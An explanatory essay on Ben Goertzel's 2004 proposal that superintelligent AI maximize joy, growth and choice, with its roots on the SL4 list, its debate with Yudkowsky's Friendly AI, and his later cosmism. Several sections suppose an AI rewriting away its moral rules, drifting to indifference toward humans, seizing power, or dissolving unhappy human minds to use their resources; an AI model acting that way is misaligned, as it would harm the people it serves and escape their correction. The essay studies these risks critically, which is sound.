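# Growth, choice and joy: Ben Goertzel's proposed values for superintelligent AI

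## Planning for superintelligence in the early 2000s

In February 2004, the American artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that machines far more intelligent than people should maximize happiness, growth and choice throughout the universe. He called this the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth and offered it as an alternative to designs that put human benefit, or the best of human morality, at the top of a machine's goals. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) started from the forecast that unless humanity destroys itself or its technology, it will soon share its region of the universe with powerful AI minds. He then asked what people could do beforehand to make the long-term result good.

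### Goertzel and the SL4 mailing list

Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University and held university posts in mathematics, computer science and psychology in the United States, New Zealand and Australia before moving into software. By 2004 he and his colleagues were building Novamente, a program they hoped would become a general intelligence. If it worked, someone would have to decide what goals to give it, so the question of values was a practical one for him.

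The research field around Goertzel barely existed. He later told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that until about 2002 it had seemed hopeless to try to interest more people in "real AI", his private name for the subject. At the first workshop he helped to organize, in 2006, he realized how many AI researchers shared his ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations.

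Much of the discussion instead took place on an email list called SL4. The list belonged to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was tiny. Three months after Goertzel's essay, Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, asked donors to match $10,000 in gifts toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and reported two confirmed members of the team that was to build the institute's AI.

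SL4 stands for "shock level 4", a level on Yudkowsky's scale of future technologies. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". Yudkowsky explained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what no longer shocked a person, not how much the person knew. Somebody at level 2 could think calmly about exploring the galaxy. Level 4 concerns the implications of superhuman intelligence, according to *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*. Moderators kept the list on that subject. A 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, warned newcomers that members usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

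These habits influenced Goertzel's essay. He spent little time defending the idea that superhuman machines are possible, and referred unprepared readers to books by the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Damien Broderick. He also took several of the ethical principles he examined from other members of the list. He had been arguing with Yudkowsky, on good terms, since at least January 2001. Goertzel (2002), an earlier essay on the morality of AI, credits SL4 and face-to-face talks with Yudkowsky for many of its ideas, and says that respectful disagreement can stimulate more thought than agreement.

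### Self-modification and the hard takeoff

The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, was new as well. Around 2002 Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel credits Shane Legg, a former employee, with suggesting the replacement in answer to an email asking for ideas. (Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article, but Goertzel learned this only later.) An AGI can think and learn across many domains, as people do, though it need not work like a human brain. The programs in use at the time were intelligent only in narrow domains. Goertzel reasoned in 2002 that because people operated these programs, some human was to blame if one of them did something immoral.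 An AGI would act on its own, so its own values would matter.

Self-modification, an AI's rewriting of its own design, made the matter urgent. An AGI of roughly human ability could revise its own program code to make itself more intelligent. The revised system would be better at programming, so it could make a further and larger improvement. In theory, its intelligence would grow exponentially. People on SL4 called an AGI that improves itself a "seed AI", and the rapid growth in intelligence that follows a "hard takeoff". Goertzel found the scenario plausible but cautioned that nobody could estimate the exponent, which determines how fast intelligence grows, and that self-improvement might run into unforeseen limits. Guesses about the speed ranged from minutes to years.

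Yudkowsky (2001) expected a fast transition to superintelligence, writing of "weeks or hours" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Three years later, Goertzel summarized his view as hours or minutes. Yudkowsky thought a fast transition was the most likely course of events, but he also had a reason to plan for one that didn't depend on the forecast. A cautious accountant for a toll bridge assumes that half the expected number of cars will pay, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will drive over it, most of them heavy trucks. Yudkowsky thought designers of an AI's goals should think like the engineer and prepare for a sudden transition, in which nobody gets to correct a serious mistake.

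Self-modification also threatens an AGI's values, because an AGI that can rewrite its code can rewrite the part that holds its moral rules. In 2002 Goertzel asked what would prevent this, and he tried to answer that question in much of his later proposal.

### Singularity and Transcension

Futurists called the upheaval that such machines would bring the technological "Singularity". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the idea in the 1980s, and by 2004 people used the word in more than one sense. Emerson at the Singularity Institute defined it as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". In Goertzel's account, new technologies would arrive faster and faster, until people had no time to learn how to use one radical invention before the next appeared. AIs would then take over inventing, at a pace humans could not follow at all. In 2002 he estimated that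 this would happen between roughly 2040 and 2060 if trends continued.

For his 2004 essay, Goertzel wanted a broader term than "Singularity" and borrowed "Transcension" from the title of a novel by Broderick and from the futurist John Smart. A Transcension is a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology at any speed. A Singularity is one kind of Transcension, but a Transcension could still come eventually even if technology advanced at a steady or slowing rate.

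Goertzel preferred the word "Transcension" because "Singularity" draws attention to the rate of change, while he cared about what the change leads to. He compared it with the appearance of language and rational thought, which turned the experience of proto-human animals into human experience. He saw no good reason to think this was the last such step. Evolution might take millions of years to produce another, but technology could do it much faster. Speed did matter to him in one respect, since people alive in 2004 could do little about a Transcension 10,000 years away. He also thought a Singularity extremely likely. But most of his ethical argument would hold even if the change were slow rather than a hard takeoff.

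### Do present choices matter?

A plan for a good Transcension is worth making only if plans can affect the result, and Goertzel admitted that they might not. He described three ways in which things could stand:

- Many different post-Transcension worlds are possible, and present choices help to determine which of them comes about.
- Mind and reality settle into the same basic state whatever anyone does now.
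- Humanity enters a realm that plenty of other minds already occupy, and the manner of its arrival makes no significant difference there.

He had no idea, he wrote, how to assign probabilities to these.

If every road leads to the same state, or into a realm that others have already shaped, one ethical decision remains: whether that destination is better than a world without a Transcension. If it is, people should work to bring the Transcension about and let reality take its course. If it is worse, they should try to prevent it. Neither answer requires anyone to choose values for an AI. Where many outcomes are possible, some better than the present order and some worse, people have to choose among kinds of Transcension as well. (A later sentence in the essay attaches this task to the realm of other minds, but the reasoning fits only the case of many outcomes.)

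Choosing an outcome by choosing an AI's values assumes that AI will do most to shape that outcome. Goertzel believed it would, because an AGI would take over the development of every other technology. If molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule) came first, people would use it to make powerful hardware for AGI. If biology came first, a detailed understanding of the brain would let them copy human intelligence in digital form and then improve it. Either way, the AGI's goals would soon guide how other technologies developed.

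His scheme is limited because it covers only the final state. An AI's values could matter a great deal to people who live through a Transcension, since they have a stake in how the machines treat them on the way, even if the universe ends up the same in every case.

### Friendly AI

The most developed proposal for an AI's values at that time was Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", an AI that benefits humans, does not harm them, and stays this way as it grows far beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a method would fail in the long run. He also thought lists of prohibitions were beside the point. The harder task was to build an AI that wants to learn what Friendliness requires, so that it can repair its programmers' mistakes. His working model of what Friendliness requires was individual volition, meaning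 that the AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that people have not chosen, and should try to fulfill their requests. Goertzel's 2002 summary described being good to humans as such an AI's top goal, which all its other goals serve. For instance, the AI keeps itself running because it can do more good that way. Goertzel admired the work, and its published version opens with his praise of it as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years, but he did not believe the proposal would succeed. He thought self-modification was extremely likely to corrupt the goal, while Yudkowsky seemed to him to consider this fairly unlikely, and he conceded that no existing theory could settle the matter.

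### Attractors

Goertzel's doubts about Friendly AI and his hopes for his own principle both rely on the idea of an attractor, which comes from the mathematics of changing systems. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. For example, a marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, wherever on the side it started. The bottom is the attractor, and the inside of the bowl is its "basin of attraction", the set of all starting points that lead to it.

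In the strict mathematical sense, a system that has entered an attractor stays there forever. Goertzel also allowed for "probabilistic attractors", which are only very likely to last, or which change slightly and gradually over time. For example, a marble in a bowl on a shaky table stays near the bottom through small jolts, but a hard enough knock could throw it out. This looser sense is the one that suits minds and societies. A value that is a probabilistic attractor will probably persist, but even a small chance of losing it at each step can add up over a very long series of self-modifications.

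He had used the idea against Yudkowsky three years earlier, in January 2001, when he suggested that "indifference to humans" might be an attractor for AIs, even those programmed to be warm and friendly (Goertzel, 2001). AIs would find one another more interesting than people, much as most people find other people more interesting than animals, and friendliness would become a lower priority for them. He drew support from his experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by imitating natural selection, in which populations ended up in the large basins almost regardless of where they began. Yudkowsky objected that evolution needs imperfect copying. A Friendly AI might not want to copy itself, and if it did, he saw no reason why it would let its offspring lose their Friendliness. Goertzel granted that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help would probably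 take that care, but he doubted that the 99th generation would.

If starting points hardly matter, as that argument implies, every path leads to the same state and there is no need to worry about an AI's first values, including Voluntary Joyous Growth. The 2004 proposal, however, requires several stable states, with an AI's first values deciding which one it settles into, much as a marble stays in whichever bowl it is dropped into. Goertzel did reason this way about an AI bent on seizing power. He thought that the basin around that outcome was fairly small, and that an AI that started near a different attractor would probably not fall into it. This was an intuition, and he said that experiments would have to wait for a self-modifying AGI.

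### Values for a post-human world

Futurists who welcomed a Transcension disagreed about what would make it good. Yudkowsky prioritized "humaneness", roughly what people wish they were. Kurzweil, as Goertzel read him, at times pictured a world much like the present one, but with better gadgets and no disease, poverty or death. In Broderick's novel, the ruling AI decides that maintaining human lives does not fit its other goals, and moves everyone into digital form before moving on to a different order of being. Goertzel thought it foolish to expect agreement, since people cannot agree on what is valuable in ordinary human life, but also foolish to ignore the question. He left aside the many moral outlooks that would reject any Transcension.

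Goertzel argued that a value system for a world beyond human minds and societies has to be very abstract. A rule such as "don't kill humans" assumes that humans exist, and the customs of any one society are even more specific. He expected those of modern America to look quite different within a couple of centuries, whether or not the Transcension happened. But a principle can also be too abstract. An instruction to do whatever is best would apply to any mind in any universe, but it would not help an AI choose between two actions. Goertzel wanted principles that were "both extremely general and reasonably clear", and he believed that happiness, growth and choice were both.

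Goertzel's proposal is open to dispute on three points. He held that an abstract value is more likely than a specific one to last as an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, whereas Yudkowsky's program depends on the hope that careful design can preserve concern for humans through the same process. Happiness, growth and choice may also be too vague to guide an AI's actions, especially when more of one means less of another. And an AI that pursued them faithfully might find better uses for the matter and energy that humans take up.

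## The three values and how Goertzel arrived at them

Goertzel settled on the wording of his principle in less than three weeks, mostly in public. On January 31, 2004, he asked the SL4 list whether anyone knew of a theory for judging whole systems of ethics, because he wanted a way to tell good ethics from bad in a superhuman AI. Two days later, he proposed a principle with two values, happiness and growth, in *ethics, joyous growth, etc* (Goertzel, 2004). He added choice in the essay of February 17, where he started from the simplest candidate, a universe with as much happiness as possible, and corrected it twice.

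### Happiness alone

Cosmic Hedonism is Goertzel's name for the view that happiness matters above everything else, and that the goal after a Transcension is to maximize total happiness in the cosmos. Goertzel admitted that nobody has a settled definition of happiness, but he did not think this defeated the view, because a Cosmic Hedonist can have an AI first work out what happiness is and then maximize it.

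His objection applies even if the definition is perfect. The happiest possible universe might be "a single massive wave of universal orgasmic joy", in which mind, intelligence and life no longer exist. He called this the problem of the "universal orgasm". It arises because Cosmic Hedonism counts only total happiness. Thought, memory and friendship matter only as means of producing it, so a consistent maximizer should replace them if some other arrangement of matter would produce more.

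Other writers call the same outcome "hedonium" or "utilitronium", meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In one example in *Philosophy through Science Fiction Stories*, the whole solar system becomes hedonium and may retain no knowledge of its human past or of great art, literature and music. The philosopher David Pearce wrote in *Social Media Unsorted Postings* that a thorough classical utilitarian, who simply adds up happiness, has to convert people's matter and energy into utilitronium, which would erase those people, their memories and human civilization.

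Some hedonists welcome that result. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) begins its defense by observing that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of identity while it lasts. If a far more intense bliss were available forever, why would anyone want it to stop? The observation shows that people in ecstasy want it to continue, but not that they would choose it in advance over everything else in their lives. Still, a Cosmic Hedonist can accept the universal orgasm without contradicting himself, and Goertzel did not try to prove otherwise. He even allowed that everybody might want it "in a sense". His thought experiment tests what the reader values. Only readers who recoil from the universal orgasm, and so discover that they care about something besides happiness, have a reason to take Goertzel's next step.

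### Adding growth

The second value came from the mailing list. One member, Jef Allbright, had proposed growth as the basic principle of ethics, and another, Curzio, had proposed an "abundance of positive qualia", meaning good experiences. Goertzel combined the two. He first called for more positive experiences for sentient minds, and more growth in both the sentient and unsentient parts of the world. He thought this principle had "no obvious stupidities", and named it the Principle of Joyous Growth. In the essay he shortened it to an instruction to maximize happiness but also maximize growth.

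Goertzel used "growth" to mean an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. A pattern is roughly a regularity that allows a simpler description of something. A new species or a new branch of mathematics would count as growth. In *Joy, Growth and Choice*, part of his Cosmist Manifesto, he later added that new patterns must develop out of old ones, expanding and improving them. A series of random novelties would therefore not be growth.

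A constant ecstasy fails this test because nothing in it develops. But Goertzel noted that a universal orgasm would pass if it involved a continually increasing amount of pattern. Growth therefore excludes stagnation but does not guarantee that individual minds survive. Goertzel confirmed this in The Cosmist Manifesto, where he wrote that joy and growth could both exist in a cosmos without individuals. Joyous Growth therefore still allows part of what made the universal orgasm disturbing, the disappearance of everyone who might enjoy it.

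Having two values also creates a problem that Cosmic Hedonism avoids. The happiest available future may not be the fastest-growing one, in which case no AI can maximize both. Goertzel proposed that an AI maximize a weighted average, aH + bG, where H is the amount of happiness, G is the amount of growth, and a and b set how much each one counts. He gave no figures for the weights, but wrote that different weights would lead to different practical outcomes, all of which fall under Joyous Growth. The principle therefore excludes the universal orgasm less firmly than it first appears to. If b is small enough, the best outcome could be a universe given over almost entirely to bliss, with only a few new patterns still emerging.

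### Adding choice

Joyous Growth has a second defect. Suppose an AI finds a mind that is miserable or produces little of interest. It could try to help that mind, or it could painlessly destroy it and use the same resources to run a happier, more creative one. Joyous Growth favors replacement. Goertzel saw that this would make humans, who are far from maximally happy, candidates for replacement. He therefore added choice as a third value and arrived at the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

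Two weeks earlier, Goertzel had treated choice as optional. He told the list, "You can add freedom and diversity in if you want", after crediting the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas with the idea that individuals should be able to choose which ethical systems they live by. By February 17, he had made choice one of the three basic values and dropped diversity. In the essay, valuing choice means that sentient beings should be able to decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation.

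Goertzel called choice "just as much a can of worms" as happiness, since it is hard to say what counts as a free choice if physical causes produce everything a mind does. He did not resolve this himself but referred readers to *Freedom Evolves* (2003), in which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that free will is compatible with a world governed by causes. Goertzel rejected Dennett's account of consciousness but found his treatment of free will clear and convincing. The Cosmist Manifesto similarly says that choosers need intentions of their own, but not an all-powerful or unpredictable will. It also describes choice as the only one of the three values that requires individual minds.

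Goertzel defined happiness about as loosely as choice. At one point in the essay he suggested that happiness could be the state of a mind that gets to determine enough of its own destiny. That makes happiness nearly the same as choice, so it is hard to see how a being could freely choose unhappiness, which he also wanted to allow. In the Cosmist Manifesto he described joy differently, as a feeling of increasing unity, togetherness and order. A person who enjoys being left alone might be very happy by the essay's definition but feel little of this joy.

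Whether valuing choice prevents an AI from replacing minds depends on whether the AI is supposed to increase choice or to respect it. An AI that increases the total amount of choice could dissolve one passive mind and create two that are more decisive. Goertzel's wording on February 2, "more experiences of free-choice for sentient minds", fits the goal of increasing choice. Replacement becomes wrong only if the wishes of existing minds matter in a way that the wishes of possible minds do not. Goertzel talked about beings deciding their own destiny, which suggests that he meant this, but he never made it a rule. He wrote that valuing choice creates a "disincentive" to dissolve bad minds, which is weaker than a prohibition.

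### When choices conflict

Choice is one of three values, and the other two can outweigh it. Goertzel said that free choice for all beings was not an absolute commandment and could not be one, since people's wills conflict all the time. When they do, his rule was to favor whichever choice would bring more happiness and growth to the universe as a whole. For example, one mind may want to leave a moon as it is while another wants to turn it into a computer for composing music. An AI that follows the rule estimates how much happiness and growth each plan would bring and supports the better one.

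The rule is clear, but it weakens the protection that choice was supposed to give. When two parties' choices conflict, the rule compares only the happiness and growth that would follow, so the earlier principle of Joyous Growth settles every conflict. If a happier and more inventive mind wanted the resources of the miserable mind, which wants to go on living, the rule would favor the happier mind, even though Goertzel introduced choice to protect the miserable one. Humans could one day be in the miserable mind's position. Goertzel could reply that the miserable mind's wish still counts in the overall weighted sum, but then the conflict rule is incomplete, because it leaves out choice, one of the three values the AI is supposed to weigh.

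Goertzel accepted that three values which can contradict one another do not make a simple goal. He wrote that some would regret the complexity, while others might find that it made the principle more subtle and fascinating. He was not entirely settled on the principle himself, and at the end of the essay he admitted strong inclinations toward two variants, pure Joyous Growth and a version that puts choice first.

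### Why compassion is not on the list

Goertzel wanted a minimal set of principles, so he left out other things he cared about if he thought they would follow from the three values. None of the three values he proposed in 2004 mentions humans. His 2002 list was longer, and he wrote then that he would like an AGI to see a great deal of value in human beings. Philip Sutton, director of strategy at Green Innovations in Melbourne, discussed the earlier list in an email, *I've just read Ben's article*, and quoted entries about preserving life, making other intelligent or living systems happy, and valuing human happiness and existence.

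Goertzel thought hardest about leaving out compassion, because he regarded it as in a sense the root of all ethics. He decided that the three values already imply it, for two reasons. First, in a universe of beings who respect one another's choices and want to spread joy and growth, being good to others is usually an effective way to get them to contribute. Second, an AI that values choice has a motive to help a struggling mind become happier and more productive instead of replacing it.

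Goertzel found support in human evolution. In a small tribe, each member often has a better chance of survival if the others are alive and healthy, so natural selection favors kindness to them, whether or not they are relatives. This produces moderate compassion, not the absolute compassion he associated with the Buddha or Mother Teresa. He conceded that the incentive is weaker in a society as large as modern America, and that purely self-interested minds placed in such a society might never develop much compassion. But he suspected that a society without compassion would collapse into anarchy, which would give way to tribes where compassion would evolve again.

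This derivation does not cover beings too weak to contribute anything. The tribal argument gives a reason to be kind to a fellow hunter, but not to an animal of no use to the tribe or a stranger too ill ever to return a favor. It also assumes that the members need each other. A member strong enough to thrive alone would gain little from keeping the others healthy and have little to fear from the collapse of their society. Goertzel's point about encouraging others to contribute has the same limit, because it works only where their contribution outweighs the burden of being kind to them.

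The three values do give the weak some protection, though by a more direct argument than the one Goertzel used. If an AI relieves a sick animal's suffering, it increases the happiness in the universe, even if the animal never does anything in return. The Cosmist Manifesto describes compassion this way, as valuing joy, growth and choice beyond the boundaries of one's own mind, body or self. But the protection depends on how much helping the animal adds to the total. If the same resources could produce more joy and growth elsewhere, an AI following these values would have reason to use them there instead.

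In October 2004, Goertzel tried a different derivation in *Universal Ethics* (Goertzel, 2004), which makes the limit clearer. He treated a mind as a bundle of patterns, each of which tends to continue into the future. A mind will therefore tend to support other minds that contain many of the same patterns. He thought this explained why people's compassion is roughly proportional to similarity. People also feel compassion for those they have been closely involved with, because a relationship creates new patterns that tend to persist as well. On this account, a being that is weak, alien and a stranger gets the least support. Goertzel acknowledged that the tendency of like to preserve like "isn't much consolation" to the patterns that do not persist.

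He also asked how much compassion would best serve his three values, and concluded that it was some, but less than the maximum. Total compassion would hold back growth in a finite universe, because existing patterns would reinforce one another so strongly that new ones could not form. It would also conflict with freedom, because minds that can choose must be able to do some evil, at least to themselves. Only joy is compatible with total compassion, and a universe that pursued joy alone would be "a pulsing field of radiant bliss", close to the universal orgasm he had rejected in February. Goertzel believed that the average human is somewhat less compassionate than would be best, but said that he could not prove it and that no existing science could measure it.

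### Nostalgia

Sutton read a draft of the February essay and objected that it omitted the "sustenance and preservation of what already exists". Goertzel named this value Nostalgia and realized he had left it out because it was not very important to him. His limit on compassion resembles this answer if total compassion means keeping every existing pattern going.

Goertzel was attached to many existing things, including his family and friends, his pets, Jimi Hendrix CDs, Haruki Murakami's novels and piñon pines. But he thought protecting them didn't require a separate value, because if they made him happy, happiness and choice already gave him a claim to keep them. He saw intrinsic value in growth but not in maintaining the past.

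This protects a thing only while some sentient being cares about it. A forest that nobody visits or thinks about matters under the three values only as a source of patterns, whereas under Sutton's value it matters simply because it exists. The two men disagree about what makes a thing valuable, and in his reply Goertzel states his position without giving Sutton a reason to change his mind.

Goertzel's second reply was that Growth and Nostalgia rarely compete. The universe is large, and much of it probably matters to nobody, so an AI could preserve the most important existing patterns and build new ones out of the rest. The two values conflict only in a "full" universe, where every piece of matter and energy belongs to a pattern that some sentient being wants to keep. In that case he would choose Growth, but he doubted that the universe would ever fill up, because growth might keep creating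 more room.

The reply is less reassuring about any particular place than about the universe as a whole, because nearby matter is easier to use than matter in another galaxy. Growth can therefore threaten an old forest or an old planet long before the universe is full. Goertzel soon gave more attention to the possibility that the universe does fill up. In his October essay he assumed that it can hold only a finite number of patterns, and he agreed with Friedrich Nietzsche that progress then requires some hardness, since old patterns have to die so that better ones can form.

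### Principles, systems and rules

Goertzel intentionally made Voluntary Joyous Growth too general to settle questions such as whether to break a promise or eat meat. He divided ethics into three levels, modeled on the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper had proposed a general aim for all scientific work and Imre Lakatos had studied "research programmes", the families of related theories that scientists develop over many years.

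| Level | In science | In ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract principle | Popper's aim: find conjectures with more empirical content than earlier ones | Voluntary Joyous Growth |
| System | A research programme, such as classical or quantum physics | The working ethics of a society, including its ways of making new rules |
| Specific item | A single theory | A single rule, such as "don't kill people" |

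The division builds on one Goertzel made two years earlier, in 2002, between basic values, which he thought most human cultures share, and derived values, which vary enormously. Nearly everyone values human life, for example, but most Americans accepted capital punishment while many other nations considered it barbaric. A value that is basic for one species may be derived for another. An AI that valued life in general might treat the value of human life as a special case, much as people treat the value of cows.

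The middle level of the table interested Goertzel most. In *Ethical theories*, the message that opened the discussion on January 31, Goertzel (2004) argued that it is very hard to call a single act ethical or unethical in isolation, just as it is hard to test a small scientific theory apart from the programme it belongs to. He thought it better to judge the whole ethical system, and he suggested three marks of a good one. First, it goes together with a healthy scientific outlook, unlike Marxist or Nazi ethics, which he thought were tied to bad science. Second, people living under it would endorse it in free discussion, an idea he took from Habermas, though he worried that people delude themselves and each other. Third, it helps those who hold it to develop psychologically.

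Two days later he revised the third mark, so that a good system should produce positive experiences and growth for the people who follow it and for the universe at large. He also told the list that such tests were meaningful only to someone who already accepts Joyous Growth. Someone who holds what he called the Principle of Human Stability, which aims to preserve the current human way of life, would need different tests.

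Under Goertzel's scheme, people can ask superhuman minds only to follow some ethical system that tends to serve the chosen principle. They cannot expect a particular answer in a particular situation. Goertzel described the ethics of modern Americans in similar terms, as a complex system of compromises that broadly promotes happiness, progress and choice. He said that no single judgment it produces is enough to condemn or vindicate it. Early in February he placed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI at the middle level, as a reasonably good ethical system that was basically compatible with Joyous Growth. He thought an AI would need a particular system like that to start with, but also a grounding in the principle and some skill at comparing systems.

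Comparing ethics with science helps to arrange ethical ideas, but it supports the top level less than it seems to. Goertzel pointed out that scientists who otherwise disagree still accept something like Popper's aim, and experiments can give evidence against a bad research programme. People don't agree in this way about the purpose of ethics, and no experiment could show that growth is worth more than stability.

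### Choosing the first premise

Goertzel did not claim that reason could close this gap. He wrote that reason draws conclusions from premises, while ethics at its most abstract is about which premises to begin with. People can justify a rule by a system and a system by a principle, but eventually they have to stop and choose a premise nonrationally. He chose to stop at abstract principles such as Voluntary Joyous Growth. Two years later, in *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel (2006) called freedom, joy and growth the values he had "chosen" and said that all three were difficult to define rigorously.

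The philosopher David Hume thought that human nature, rather than reason, makes the choice, while Buddhists point to a higher self that recognizes its unity with the rest of the universe. Goertzel thought each was partly right. Some of what people find convincing comes from peculiarities of the human brain, and some, he suggested, comes from attractors that appear in many kinds of complex system. A principle that came from such attractors would be in harmony with the universe, in a sense he developed elsewhere in his philosophy, but he added that this would not make it logically correct.

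Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of SL4, thought Goertzel had not gone far enough. Smigrodzki (2004), in *RE: Ethical theories*, objected that joyous growth is still a goal that appeals to whoever proposes it. He argued that a real standard for comparing ethical systems would have to be independent of the observer's desires, as science is. He proposed predicting which ethical rules people will come to accept, and preferring the systems that generate them. His objection is fair as a description, and Goertzel had in effect already conceded it. But predicting that a rule will be widely accepted does not give anyone a reason to follow it, and preferring such rules is itself a choice of premise.

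Goertzel acknowledged in an aside that, as a modern American, he was projecting his own culture onto the transhuman future. He wrote that it was "clearly no coincidence" that Voluntary Joyous Growth fits modern urban American ethics better than the ethics of many other cultures. He saw American culture as more concerned with individual choice, progress and pleasure than the cultures of Arabia, China or the Mbuti people of central Africa. He repeated the point in 2006, when he described his three values as defined only relative to the human cultural and cognitive patterns in his own mind.

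This admission fits poorly with the three-level scheme. In 2002 Goertzel had placed cultural variation mainly among derived values and treated basic values as largely shared, but here one culture influences even the most abstract level. Sutton's interest in preservation and the Principle of Human Stability are no less abstract than growth, and a society that prized continuity might have put one of them at the top.

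Goertzel's partial defense was that America and culturally similar places were doing most of the work that would lead to a Transcension, so perhaps it made sense for their philosophies to suit the world that followed. This may explain why people who build such technology tend to like growth and choice, but it does not show that those values are right for everyone else who would have to live with the results. Goertzel seems to have recognized this problem, because he also hoped that a broad group of people would choose the guiding principle, rather than one person or a tiny research team.

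## The values within Goertzel's cosmism

In 2004 Goertzel proposed happiness, growth and choice as goals for a machine. By 2010 he was recommending nearly the same three values to people, as part of a philosophy of life he called cosmism. Along the way he tried to show in two ways that they were more than a personal preference. He argued that they suit the universe itself, and he described growth and choice as opposite movements between the possible and the actual.

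### From an AI's goals to a way of life

Goertzel applied the principle to himself as well as to machines. In 2004 he described himself as strongly motivated to spread choice, growth and joy throughout the universe. A year later he repeated the principle in *The Path to Posthumanity*, written with Stephan Bugaj. In *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), he used the three values to justify how he spent his time. He doubted that the universe has any ultimate meaning or foundation, but he thought the search for one was worthwhile because it contributes to freedom, joy and growth. He gave the example of his own career, in which speculative metaphysics had led to a philosophy of mind, which then led to the design of Novamente.

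The Hidden Pattern sets out Goertzel's patternist philosophy, the view that mind and world consist of patterns. This view let him define the three values for any kind of mind. Growth was still an increase in pattern, but Goertzel added that more intense patterns bring more intense experience, so a growing universe also becomes more aware. A system has choice when it models several possible futures internally and uses the model to decide what to do. Joy occurs when a system achieves its goals and the response overwhelms the whole system, while "spiritual joy" comes from harmony between a mind and its surroundings. Growth and choice also reinforce each other, because minds that can picture many futures tend to be good at producing new patterns, and only fairly complex patterns can support such minds.

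These definitions depend on who applies them, because a pattern has to make something simpler and minds may disagree about what is simple. An AI that judged simplicity differently from people would therefore see growth, joy and choice in different places. Goertzel suggested that an AI should at least find simple whatever people find simple, so that it would recognize the three values wherever people do.

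In mid-2009 Goertzel set out to write a few pages of notes on technology and philosophy. He wrote a series of blog entries instead, most of them in a few 18-hour days, and turned them into a book the next year. He first defined cosmism as an effort to live "in a positive way" while understanding more and more of the universe. He then specified what "a positive way" meant by adding joy, growth and freedom to the definition, so the values he had worked out for a superintelligence became his answer to how a person should live.

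### Cosmism and its sources

In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) defined cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos "in its inner, outer and social aspects". By "practical" he meant that it should guide people in daily life as well as describe the world. He chose the name for lack of a better one, because "Transhumanism" emphasized humans and "Singularitarianism" tied the philosophy to one hypothetical event.

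Goertzel traced the word "cosmism" to the Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth century and named Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of spaceflight theory, as the most famous. Tsiolkovsky believed that colonizing space would perfect the human race and bring immortality and a carefree existence. He also held that atoms are in some sense animate, and Goertzel's list of principles opens with a similar idea, that everything has some form of awareness. More recently, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had used "Cosmist" for people who favor building superintelligent machines because they think the fate of one species matters little on a cosmic scale. Goertzel considered both uses generally harmonious with his, but his account of them takes two pages and relies on Wikipedia, and he said he was largely ignoring their particulars. The two uses also differ over humanity's future, since Tsiolkovsky wanted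 to perfect humanity and de Garis's Cosmists are willing to let machines surpass it.

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist who died in 2010, was a more personal influence. Goertzel dedicated the book to him. The two had worked together around the turn of the century to commercialize supercompilation, Turchin's method for automatically improving computer programs. Turchin also developed a theory of "metasystem transitions", steps in evolution at which a new level of control emerges over existing systems. Goertzel called Turchin's book *The Phenomenon of Science*, written in the 1960s, one of the most elegant statements of cosmist scientific philosophy. But he never explicitly discussed cosmism with Turchin, so the dedication is better evidence that they had similar outlooks than that Goertzel took particular ideas from him.

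Turchin's theory fits well with the cosmist view of humans as one stage in the development of mind. Goertzel wrote that people are more intelligent than the animals they evolved from and capable of richer experience, and that they will probably create minds that exceed them in the same ways. He adapted a list of ten convictions from fellow futurist Giulio Prisco, including that some people will remain human with many more options while others grow into something else. Prisco explained that "will" in the list expressed intention, not certainty. Goertzel saw no need to give up family, sex, money or "raspberry-flavored dark chocolate" to prepare for this future.

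Cosmists are also supposed to take nothing as axiomatic and to keep every belief open to revision. Goertzel called a related attitude "creative nihilism", the view that nothing has absolute meaning or value, which differs from the view that nothing has any meaning or value at all. He applied it to his own book, writing that he might disagree with parts of it within a month. He expected not to be upset if more advanced minds found cosmism as silly as every other human philosophy, as long as it had helped people through the transition.

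This openness is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's 2004 plan for an AI that would keep Voluntary Joyous Growth through every revision of itself. An AI that took nothing as axiomatic would have to be open to revising joy, growth and choice too. Goertzel could reply that changing values is itself a form of growth, but then growth would be the one value the AI could not revise.

### The three values in a person's life

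Goertzel intended joy, growth and choice as goals for individuals, other sentient beings and the cosmos as a whole. Growth in the cosmos means that new patterns keep developing out of old ones, while growth in a person means learning and making things. Goertzel expected that once technology had ended the need to work, people would mainly create art. He counted as art any new pattern made for minds to appreciate, including a theorem or a scientific theory.

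Goertzel had already chosen growth in his own life. In The Hidden Pattern he described a trade-off caused by the brain's limited capacity. A monk who spends the day walking, raking leaves and meditating has attention free to observe his own mind, and may find peace. Someone absorbed in mathematics or business has little attention left for this. Goertzel chose the complex life and accepted that he was "a lot less enlightened" than he could have been.

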